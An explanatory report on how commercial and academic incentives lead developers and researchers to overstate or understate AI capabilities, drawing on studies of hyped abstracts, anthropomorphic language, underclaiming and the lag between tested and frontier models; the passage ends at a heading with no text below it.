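# How incentives shape claims about AI capabilities in laboratory and academic reports

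## What counts as overstating or understating a capability, and who has reasons to do it?

Claims about AI capabilities are statements about what AI systems can do, such as write software, diagnose an illness, prove a theorem or help someone build a weapon. Overstating a capability means claiming that a system can do more than the evidence supports. Understating it means claiming less than the evidence supports, or less than a fair test would show. Most technical claims come from developers and academic researchers. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train and release AI models, report on their own products, while academic researchers report on systems they have built and on the developers' models. Both groups can gain or lose depending on how readers interpret the results.

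Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, map who reads test scores and what they do with them. Customers use scores to choose between products whose abilities they cannot easily judge. Funders direct money towards developers whose models score well. Regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so they act on public results, incident reports and press coverage. The press decides which scores get attention. Developers adjust their training in response to the scores.

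### Documents and terms

Most of these claims appear in preprints, benchmark announcements and system cards. A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review. In a benchmark announcement, typically a blog post on launch day, a developer compares a new model's test scores with those of its rivals. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a longer document that a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and risks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the developer may meet this requirement in the system card (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the online archive AGORA).

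A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. SB 53 instead defines the term by the amount of computation used in training, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a model keeps its legal status after better ones appear. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, thinking time and software that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

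### One result, several framings

In a hypothetical test, a developer's new model completes 310 of 500 coding tasks, or 62%. The developer's previous model completed 41% of the same tasks, the best rival model 60%, and experienced programmers 88%.

A launch post could truthfully report that the model sets a new record and cuts its predecessor's failures by more than a third, from 59% to 38%. A cautious reviewer could write that the model leads its nearest rival by two points, or ten tasks, which may be luck because chance alone gives a single score on 500 tasks an uncertainty of about four points either way. A critic could write, also truthfully, that the model fails on nearly four tasks in ten and leaves more than three times as many undone as a human programmer. These writers differ only in framing, which is the choice of wording, comparison, scope and emphasis used to present a result.

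The 62% is also less certain than it looks. If the tester lets the model run its code and try again, the score might rise to 70%; without tools it might drop to 45%. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is evidence for an inference about capability, never a direct measurement, and that the inference depends on what the tester assumes it means to be capable at the task. A weak setup makes a score too low, which is why *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, treats results as a lower bound and asks for more detail on elicitation. Scores can also be too high when benchmark questions end up in the training data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

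### False, exaggerated and selective claims

A false statement misreports what happened, as when the developer in the example reports a score of 62% as 72%. Such cases seem to be the minority. An exaggerated statement stretches a real result, as in "the model programs as well as a professional". *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies exaggeration in machine-learning papers and defines it as wording that amplifies a claim beyond what the paper's evidence supports. It scores each claim on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of marking it true or false, because the claims it examines are rarely outright false.

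Reports often overstate capabilities by comparing models with people. A much-cited 2017 paper claimed "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Its classifier sorted images similar to those it had learned from, which is a different job from diagnosing whatever condition a patient happens to have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points to developers' reports that describe a model as scoring "above human average" without clearly stating which humans it was compared with.

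Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out the rest. If a developer ran twelve benchmarks and published only the four on which its model leads, each number would be correct, but the overall picture would still be an overstatement. Selection can also begin before there are any results, when developers choose which evaluations to run. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), an interviewee from a developer said that evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

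These categories describe how a claim compares with the evidence available at the time, not whether anyone meant to mislead. Executives who said in 2015 and 2017 that self-driving cars were almost solved were overstating, even though driverless taxis have since gone into service.

### Where the incentive explanation comes from

Complaints about inflated claims in AI date back to at least 1976, when Drew McDermott criticized researchers for their lack of self-discipline. The modern version of the argument draws heavily on *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), which criticizes four habits in machine-learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and borrowing loaded words such as "reading comprehension" for narrow tasks.

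Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that peer reviewers contribute to loose scholarship by rewarding novelty and the appearance of technical depth. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice, early in a PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The press and investors may also contribute. Hints of human-level performance make headlines, investors sometimes fund a startup on the strength of a single paper, and in Lipton's experience press coverage helps to attract them. Lipton and Steinhardt label all this speculation, and they concede that it may be hard to tell whether loose scholarship attracted the investors or the investors encouraged it. They also list causes that have little to do with reward, including complacency after real successes and a field growing faster than its supply of experienced reviewers.

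Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, gives money a larger role. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, eighteen times the 2013 figure, and much of it came from investors who expected quick returns. Thais uses Rayner's term "novelty trap" for the result, in which researchers gain by exaggerating the speed and inventiveness of their work and playing down doubts about safety and reliability. Companies can then profit from marketing abilities that may not exist. Thais's examples include Baidu, the Chinese technology company, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to get better numbers for its marketing. In this account, funding, press coverage and research culture reinforce one another, but Thais puts much of the responsibility on researchers, who control how they describe their own systems.

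Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability without rigorous empirical or theoretical support, and counts a result as support only if it holds outside the original experiment. This severe standard would label many honest first results as hype, and the proportional definition that James and colleagues use is easier to apply. Another difficulty is that several of the causes Thais describes are failures of method, such as testing a system under controlled laboratory conditions and then releasing it into less controlled ones, and a researcher with nothing to gain could make the same mistake.

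Both accounts look mainly at exaggeration. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, drew attention to the opposite fault, scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are less capable than they are. Bowman notes that people who overclaim are usually talking about their own methods, while those who underclaim are often talking about somebody else's.

### What each incentive predicts

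An incentive explanation is useful only if it commits itself to a direction and to a place where the slant should be largest.

| Incentive | Who feels it | Predicted slant | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, investment and hiring | Developers | Overstatement | Launch announcements, periods of fundraising |
| Citations and press attention | Academics, and developers who publish papers | Overstatement of the authors' own method | Titles and abstracts |
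| Publishing a critique, or motivating a new method | Academics | Understatement of existing systems | Descriptions of earlier or rival models |
| Staying below a capability threshold | Developers | Understatement of dangerous abilities | Results close to the threshold |
| Avoiding liability and public alarm | Developers | Understatement, or silence | Statements about serious harm |
| Wanting to be believed | Everyone | Smaller slant in both directions | Claims that outsiders can check quickly |

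One company can therefore have reason to overstate some capabilities and understate others. It benefits from a strong coding score in its launch post. It may also benefit from a weak score in its system card on a test of help with weapons, because a model that crosses a threshold needs further safeguards and perhaps further testing. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If incentives matter as much as their critics suppose, reports should overstate commercial abilities and understate dangerous ones. But a company may also have reason to overstate a dangerous ability, because a frightening ability can make a product seem powerful.

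Academics with a new method also benefit when it looks strong and existing systems look weak, since the gap between the two is their contribution. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) found that machine learning papers with more visionary abstracts went on to attract more citations and media attention, even after allowing for peer reviewers' evaluations. This shows that bold wording is rewarded, but not how many researchers write with the reward in mind.

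SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies to overstating the risk as well as understating it. It doesn't cover exaggerated claims about coding ability unless they bear on catastrophic risk. Cautious legal departments may decide it is safest to publish only what the law requires, which would make reports more likely to omit information than to misstate it.

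The main restraint on misstating capabilities is the wish to be believed. As Bowman explains, this applies to critics too. Some researchers may stress a system's limits in the hope of discouraging harmful uses, but a company that already runs the system can see that it works, and will then have little reason to trust the same researchers when they correctly warn that it does harm. For developers, the restraint is probably strongest when they report a released model's results on a public benchmark, because outsiders can repeat the test within days. It is probably much weaker for unreleased models and internal safety tests, since much of that information stays inside the companies, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

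### What it takes to blame an incentive

Even when someone has a motive to slant a claim and the claim is slanted, the motive may not be the cause. To show that it is, a researcher needs a reference point for the true capability, a measurement of how far the claim departs from it, and evidence that this gap varies with the incentive.

The hardest part of judging whether a claim overstates or understates a capability is finding something to compare it with, because nobody observes capability directly. One option is a second test, run with better elicitation by people who have no stake in the result, though Dave and colleagues caution that evaluators may have conflicts of interest if the developers they test also pay them. Another is to hold the results fixed and examine only the wording. Qiu and colleagues did this by having a language model write many abstracts, from cautious to visionary,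 based on the same methods and results, and then placing the paper's real abstract on that scale. This separates bold wording from strong findings, but it does not show whether the findings are sound.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the model tested in each of thousands of academic papers with the best one publicly available at the time. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-5 set at 150. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A paper may test an old model and reach a conclusion that a new model would also support.

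Measuring a gap between reported and retested scores does not explain it. If outsiders retested twenty models and found the developers' scores four points too high on average, a shared bug in the scoring software could be the cause. If the excess were nine points for models launched just before a funding round and one point for the others, the incentive to raise money would be a plausible cause, but not a proven one. Companies may raise money when they have a strong new model, and they may also test that model in the greatest hurry, so rushed testing could explain the larger errors. The most convincing comparisons keep the model and the test the same and change only what the writer stands to gain.

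Other explanations have to be given their chance, and most of them leave traces of their own:

- **Cost.** If researchers test cheap models because they cannot afford better ones, the gap should shrink when someone else pays, whatever conclusion the paper reaches.
- **Lack of access.** Some models or settings are closed to outsiders, and the gap should narrow soon after a developer opens them.
- **Publication delay.** A paper can be up to date when its authors run the experiment and stale when a journal prints it. Measuring from the date of the test removes this part of the gap.
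- **Honest error.** Careless mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth. Errors that consistently favour the writer need a further explanation, although a shared bad method can also push everyone the same way.
- **Writing software.** Qiu and colleagues found that rhetoric in machine-learning abstracts grew sharply stronger after 2023, and they attribute most of the rise to authors' use of language models as writing aids.

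Gringras and Salahshoor mention delay and access among the possible reasons for the lag they found, but say they do not know why researchers chose the models they did. The effect of writing software is hard to separate from the effect of incentives. Competition for attention was already intense before 2023, so it cannot explain a sudden jump by itself, but an author still decides whether to keep the bolder sentence that the software proposes. Comparing authors who use the same software but have different amounts to gain would help distinguish the two effects.

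## Do the titles and abstracts of AI papers claim more than their results support?

Far more people read a paper's title and abstract than its methods, so authors who want attention have most to gain from bold wording there. Competition for that attention is intense. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received more than 10,000 submissions for 2025 and nearly twice as many for 2026. But a remarkable result can justify strong wording, so counting words like "novel" is not enough to show that a paper exaggerates.

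### Separating style from substance

Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each abstract with machine-written versions based on the same results. A language model extracts the methods, experiments and results from a paper, leaving out the surrounding narrative. A model then writes 30 abstracts from that extract, each in the voice of a different character and within 15 words of the original's length. The characters include an overly cautious statistician, a sleep-deprived PhD student facing a deadline, and imitations of well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus.

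Another language model acts as judge. It reads two abstracts of the same paper and picks the one that makes the stronger, more sensational claims. Qiu and colleagues first had it compare every pair of characters on 20 papers, which took 8,700 comparisons. They turned the wins into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank sports teams from match results. The model gives each character a strength, π, and assumes that

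P(A beats B) = π<sub>A</sub> / (π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>)

The character's score is the natural logarithm of π.

Suppose the judge compares a cautious character with a visionary one on 20 papers and picks the visionary version as bolder 18 times. The visionary character is then nine times as strong, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the cautious character has a strength of 1, the two scores are 0 and about 2.2. Now suppose the judge finds a paper's real abstract bolder than the cautious version and tamer than the visionary one. A strength of 3 best fits those two outcomes and gives a score of about 1.1, halfway between the characters. An abstract that beat every character would get an infinite score under this rule, so Qiu and colleagues also assume that extreme scores are rare, which pulls such cases towards the middle.

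In the study, scores for 8,485 ICLR submissions ranged from −4.74 to 4.53. A one-unit gap means the judge is expected to pick the bolder abstract about 73% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also asked 42 people with computer science degrees to make some of the same comparisons, and the majority verdict matched the judge's in 88% of those comparisons.

The judge sees only the two abstracts, not the results. A high score therefore means that the authors described their findings more boldly than a language model usually would, but the findings might still justify the bolder wording.

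### What bold abstracts gain

Each extra unit of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets, after Qiu and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' average score, the subfield and the year. An extra point from reviewers, by comparison, was associated with about 89 more citations. Outside AI, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 130,000 abstracts from *PNAS*, *Science* and *Nature* in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*. They found that promotional language also predicted more citations and more mentions in online media.

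This does not prove that the wording causes the attention. Famous researchers may write more boldly and also attract citations whatever they write, and Qiu and colleagues do not adjust for who the authors are. Some ideas are important in ways that reviewers miss, and their authors may sense this and write more boldly. Citations are also very uneven, so a few celebrated papers with bold abstracts could account for much of the average gain. A better test would be to post each paper with a cautious or a bold abstract, chosen at random, and compare how much attention the two groups received.

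Reviewers seem indifferent to bold abstracts. The correlation between rhetorical strength and reviewers' scores was −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qiu and colleagues point out that reviewers read the whole paper, while a wider audience may read little beyond the abstract. If authors overstate because they are rewarded for it, the reward probably comes more from readers after publication than from the people who decide on acceptance. But if authors wrote more boldly to compensate for weak papers, and reviewers were partly taken in, the two effects could cancel out and also produce a correlation near zero.

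Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, asking a language model to rate each abstract's overclaiming from 1 to 10, given the paper's methods and results. Most papers got a 2 or a 3, and each extra point was associated with about 26 fewer citations. The estimate is imprecise, and they consider such ratings too coarse and unstable to rely on. Still, the rating comes closer to measuring overstatement than the rhetorical score does, and it gives no sign that overstatement brings more citations.

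### Checking claims against a paper's own evidence

James and colleagues compared claims directly with evidence in 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Eight language models picked out 10,641 sentences stating the papers' own contributions from the abstracts and introductions. For each claim, the models searched the rest of the paper for supporting text, tables and figures. They then gave the claim an overstatement score from 0 to 1, first using the paper alone and then again with each peer review. The reviews raised the scores slightly, mostly for claims that had looked fine at first.

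A small demonstration shows what raises the score. James and colleagues took a finding from an earlier paper, that the numbers a model uses to represent sentences drift towards a central point during training, and worded it in several ways without changing the evidence:

| Wording | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that the drift is one of several processes at work | 0.1 |
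| The representations move towards the centre, with more areas now better defined | 0.2 |
| The drift is "consistent" and "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| The authors "formally prove" that the representations converge at the centre | 0.85 |

The last version scores worst because the paper contains measurements and plots but no proof. Across the larger dataset, highly scored claims contain more words that express certainty ("guaranteed"), completeness ("fully") or exact quantity, and slightly fewer that refer to evidence ("show", "demonstrate"). Other common faults are limited experiments, missing detail about methods, and conclusions that go beyond what was tested, such as a claim about "LLMs" in general based on tests of a few models.

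To check these scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated only 30 claims. Their agreement with the models was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. James and colleagues call this substantial, although a common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require at least 0.67. Unusually, they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. They also set no threshold for calling a claim overstated, so the scores do not show what share of AI papers overstate their results.

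An abstract can match the paper's results and still mislead. If researchers compare their method with badly tuned versions of competing methods, it may look like an improvement when it is no better than what already existed.

### How AI writing tools changed abstracts

Promotional language in abstracts was increasing long before researchers could use chatbots to edit them. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) tracked 139 promotional adjectives in nearly 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Between 1985 and 2020, 133 of them became more common. The increases matched earlier ones in funding applications, which suggests that researchers learned to promote their work when applying for money and then did the same in their papers. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), Cunningham,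 Smyth and Smyth analyzed 17 million papers published since 2000 and found a steady rise in the same kind of words in all 23 fields they studied, with computer science now ranking first.

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. In an abstract of typical length, that looks like a modest increase, from about two such words to three. The rate rose more slowly in fields outside machine learning, and the gap widened after 2022.

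In Qiu and colleagues' data, by contrast, the sharp rise after 2023 followed a slight decline from 2018 to 2022. The two patterns may be compatible, because word counts rise when results improve and authors describe them accordingly, whereas Qiu and colleagues compare each abstract with others that describe the same results. Their sample also includes rejected papers.

AI writing tools can make text bolder even if the author isn't trying to promote anything. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 rewrite 3,000 passages from language-technology papers published in 2022, before such tools were in wide use. They used ordinary prompts that colleagues and students said they used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty experts compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and rated the rewrites as clearer overall and more exciting.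 A researcher who wants help with grammar may therefore get a more enthusiastic paper too. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and newer ones may behave differently.

Qiu and colleagues found the same tendency while building their characters. Although they told the language model not to be too promotional, two-thirds of the characters wrote more boldly than the human authors had. Cautious characters were also much harder to produce than bold ones.

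AI writing tools may also strengthen claims by removing expressions of doubt. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared papers from four leading conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that hedging language fell by 23%. Changing "may improve" to "improves" strengthens a claim without adding any boastful language.

Qiu and colleagues looked for a link between language models and the sharp rise after 2023. They sorted 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical strength and estimated how much of each group's text came from a language model. The estimate was 9.0% for the most restrained group and 20.9% for the boldest. Their detector doesn't seem to flag writing just for being bold, because it found almost no machine-written text in bold abstracts from earlier years. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that abstracts with the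 most AI-typical vocabulary contain about 30% more promotional words than those with the least. That figure needs some caution, because a few of the AI-typical words, such as "groundbreaking", are also promotional.

Incentives therefore explain only part of the recent jump. How much the software explains is uncertain, because authors who already liked bold language may have adopted it more eagerly, and averages for ten groups are weak evidence about individual papers. The slow rise before 2023 fits an incentive explanation better, especially where Millar and colleagues found the same words in funding applications.

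### Human-like language in abstracts and headlines

An author can also suggest too much by describing software as if it were a person. To say that a model "understands" a text is to imply more than a set of reading questions can establish. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how common such language is. Their method hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model guess what belongs in the gap. The score is

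A = log(P<sub>human</sub> / P<sub>non-human</sub>)

where the two probabilities are those of human pronouns such as "he" or "she" and non-human ones such as "it". Take the sentence "the model struggles with long documents", with "the model" hidden. If the human pronouns get 6% and the non-human ones 2%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means that both kinds of pronoun fit equally well. Most technical sentences fall well below zero. In one random sample the average was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

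Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to another 55,000 in computational linguistics. Human-like language increased in both collections, and papers about language models used more of it than others. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) extended the work to the end of 2024 with a simpler statistic, the share of abstracts that contain at least one sentence scoring above zero. In computer science that share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and among papers that mention large language models it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

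The trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves, which evidently depend a good deal on which papers and system names the researchers include. By the same count, only 11% of computational linguistics abstracts contained such a sentence in 2022, even though Cheng and colleagues had found human-like language to be especially common in that field.

Cheng and colleagues gathered 13,719 headlines and opening lines from news articles that cited papers in their collection, and found more human-like language in the headlines than in the papers' abstracts. The difference remained when they looked only at papers that journalists had cited, so journalists choosing papers with livelier abstracts cannot fully explain it. Headlines did not become significantly more human-like over time. Competition for readers could plausibly explain the gap, but headlines are also shorter and more casual than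 abstracts, and everyday verbs tend to be the ones people use about other people.

Human-like language is a weak guide to overstatement because it can also appear in statements about models' limits. One of the sentences that Cheng and colleagues list as scoring high for human-like language is a warning that language models do not really think and often make elementary mistakes. "Fail" and "struggle" raise the score, as does "learn", a standard technical term in the field. Ibrahim and Cheng also describe the use of such language as automatic and unconscious, even among experts, so incentives are not needed to explain it.

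### Titles

Researchers have studied titles much less than abstracts. In a light-hearted study, *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title*, Alyakin (2025) counted titles that imitate *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models. By December 2025, arXiv, the website where most AI preprints appear, had 717 titles containing "all you need", 200 of them from that year. Taken literally, such a title means that one ingredient is sufficient, which is rarely true. Most readers probably recognise the joke, and Alyakin did not check any of the titles against the papers' results. The phrase is also rare, given that arXiv received some 244,000 papers in 2024 alone.

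Alyakin's experience suggests that formal publication can tone a title down. He and his colleagues posted a medical preprint with a title that began "Metformin: We need to either put it in our drinking water". The version published in a journal had a title that began "Exploration of Residual Confounding in Analyses of Associations of Metformin Use". Many AI papers reach most of their readers as preprints, before any editor can ask for changes.

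The best-known dispute over an AI title concerns *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft about early tests of GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Microsoft had a commercial interest in how people saw GPT-4 because it was a major investor in OpenAI, which had built the model. "Sparks" is a metaphor, and there is no clear test for whether a system shows them. The abstract was more definite. In it, Bubeck and his colleagues proposed that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

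Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, include some of the evidence people were discussing, such as GPT-4's advice on stacking objects, its drawings, and a request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes in which every line rhymes, along with cases where it made things up. Examples like these can show that a model does something surprising, but not how often it succeeds or how it compares with people across most tasks, which a claim about AGI requires.

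The slides also quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He argued that the claim was entirely open to interpretation and asked whether a calculator might also qualify as early, incomplete AGI. An undated personal essay, *sparks of agi dazzle computer scientists*, praised the paper as entertaining and persuasive but called for properly formulated hypotheses and rigorous tests. The company made use of the attention. Bubeck was the first guest on Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Frontiers*, which the company introduced with talk of "a phase change for artificial intelligence".

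Models released since then can do far more than GPT-4, so the title may now look like a good forecast. But as a description of what Bubeck and colleagues had measured in 2023, it still has the weakness Marcus identified, because it is hard to name a test result that would have proved it wrong.

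## Why do academic papers also understate what AI can do?

Authors who oversell their own results may also undersell earlier systems. Bowman collected examples of this from research on language technology. In most of them, the original finding was sound, but later authors cited it as evidence for a broader claim.

### Old failures and trick questions

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that it fooled the leading systems but not people. The strongest system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary questions and 39 on one of the altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the ordinary questions and 69 on the altered set, where it made half as many errors as the earlier system. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning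 systems", and other widely cited papers made similar claims.

The problem is harder to notice when researchers keep studying an old model, as many did for years with BERT, a language model from 2018. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Most methods for analysing BERT would have worked on DeBERTa without changes.

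Such delays can be justified, since careful analysis takes time and researchers often want a model in which others have already seen the effect they are studying. But an old failure is weaker evidence about new models than an old success is, because developers preserve what a model does well and try to remove its faults when they build its successor.

Some benchmarks exaggerate failure because they contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly, and the question writers keep going until they have 1,000 that it fails. It scores zero on those 1,000, and models built in a similar way will also do badly on them. The writers could assemble such a set for any model that makes mistakes, and even for a careful person, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions. These tests help researchers find weaknesses,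 but Bowman considers absolute scores on them meaningless as a measure of ability. Talmor and colleagues nevertheless cited one in 2020 as evidence that language models ignore negation.

Authors sometimes treat a philosophical argument as evidence about performance. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Under that definition, a program could translate perfectly without any grasp of meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a model will do on a language task, though several later papers cited it as if it could.

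### Fighting hype or promoting a method?

Bowman thinks authors often play down progress in reaction to hype. Researchers have good reason to doubt impressive benchmark scores, having repeatedly seen them followed by disappointing systems. He still considers the resulting pessimism harmful, because researchers waste time on problems that newer models no longer have, and the field loses credibility with funders, journalists and companies. Experts who keep suggesting that today's systems barely work also make it harder to persuade anyone to prepare for the effects of highly capable AI.

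When Bowman shared a draft online, one reader accepted the examples but doubted that a wish to counter hype explained them. The reader argued that many of the authors were describing a weakness in existing systems to introduce their own remedy, and that it would be odd to fight hype by saying AI cannot do something and then presenting a system that can. For example, Jang and Lukasiewicz cited Bender and Koller's argument to motivate a new training technique, although a model trained with it would still learn only from text. The reader attributed other cases to carelessness, such as a survey that seemed to have copied an outdated description from earlier papers.

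Another reader pointed to Delphi, a system for making moral judgments. Its creators reported 91% accuracy, against 52% for GPT-3, which was close to chance. But GPT-3 had received no examples of the task. With a few examples and a better prompt, it reached about 84%. The reader noted that the abstract omitted this figure. Bowman agreed that the draft had been too charitable about some authors' motives, although the published paper still names hype as a common cause.

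The readers' explanation fits authors' incentives better. Someone promoting a new method can overstate one system and understate another in the same sentence.

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how common this style of introduction is. The study used a language model to rate about 64,000 abstracts from 2022 to early 2025 by how much they discussed the limitations of large language models. The largest group, 38.6%, mentioned a limitation only briefly, and the rating guide's example of a brief mention is a justification for a new method. Of the abstracts that referred to language models, nearly half fell into this group. However, the group includes brief mentions of every kind, and the ratings do not show whether the limitations were exaggerated.

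A further 14,648 papers discussed limitations in more depth. Their number grew even faster than the number of papers on language models overall, and by early 2025 they made up more than 30% of that total. This growth is not in itself evidence of understatement, because many of these papers deal with bias or security, and a very capable model can have serious faults of both kinds.

### How far behind are the models that researchers test?

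Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag across a much larger set of papers. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that had tested named models on practical tasks, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper they calculated

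gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

For papers that test several models, the calculation counts only the strongest, which gives the smallest gap. Among the 12,668 papers with usable scores, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company. About one in six papers tested the best model available.

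The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers used improved only about two-thirds as fast.

These figures depend heavily on when the authors ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. For example, they would count undated tests in a paper published on 1 September 2025 as run on 5 March. GPT-5 came out in August, so they would not fault the paper for leaving it out. If the tests had actually taken place in late August, this assumption would make the paper look more up to date than it was.

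Changing the assumption changes the result a great deal:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days (the main estimate) | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: the 746 usable papers that state a test date | 3.52 |

About 94% of the papers behind the main estimate don't state a date, so theirs is assumed. The figure for papers that do state one is close to the figure that assumes a full year's delay, so the typical delay may be nearer a year than six months, and the main estimate of 10.45 points may be too high. But papers that state a date are unusual in other ways. 28% of medical papers do, compared with 5% of coding papers, and the papers with readable full texts come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller. The gap was positive and growing under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried,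 but its size could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 points.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 of them named such a model. Most of the others referred to "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

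### Do critics choose weaker models?

A researcher who wanted AI to fail could test a weak model. If this were common, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor registered that prediction before analysing the data, but the data did not support it. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.79 to 0.20). Even a difference at the top of that range would be trivial compared with the median gap of 10.45 points.

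This is the best available evidence against the idea that critics deliberately pick weak models. The result is more striking because weaker models fail more often, so negative papers should have larger gaps even if no author deliberately chose a weak model. One possible explanation for the result is that researchers set harder tasks as models improve, which keeps the share of disappointing results about the same. If so, the harder tasks could also hide a small amount of deliberate selection.

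The evidence has other weak points. A language model labelled the conclusions as positive or negative, and its agreement with human coders was 0.72, just below Gringras and Salahshoor's minimum of 0.75. Random mislabelling would shrink any real difference. They also left out author affiliations, which they had planned to include as a rough guide to who had access to better models. An author can also make a strong model fail with a poor prompt or trick questions, and neither would show up in the gap.

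The null result also doesn't rule out the motive that Bowman's readers described. A paper that promotes its own method by making an older one look worse would probably count as positive, because its main conclusion is that something works.

The remaining explanations are cost, access and delay, though Gringras and Salahshoor could not measure how much each contributes. They had planned to compare each paper with the best *affordable* model of its time, but lacked a record of past prices. Some evidence suggests that cost matters. In 4,014 papers, the authors apparently tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. In most of these cases, they used GPT-3.5 when they could have used GPT-4. If the assumed test dates are right, slow publication cannot explain this, but price could. Cost also led Gringras and Salahshoor to replace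 the model they had originally chosen for their own analysis with one that cost about 7% as much.

Publication delay matters more to readers than to authors because readers see the paper only when it comes out. Measuring the gap from the test date excludes that delay. The estimate of 14.84 points, which assumes no delay, is roughly the gap between the tested model and the best one on the day of publication, and that gap keeps growing while people cite the paper.

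### From one model to "AI"

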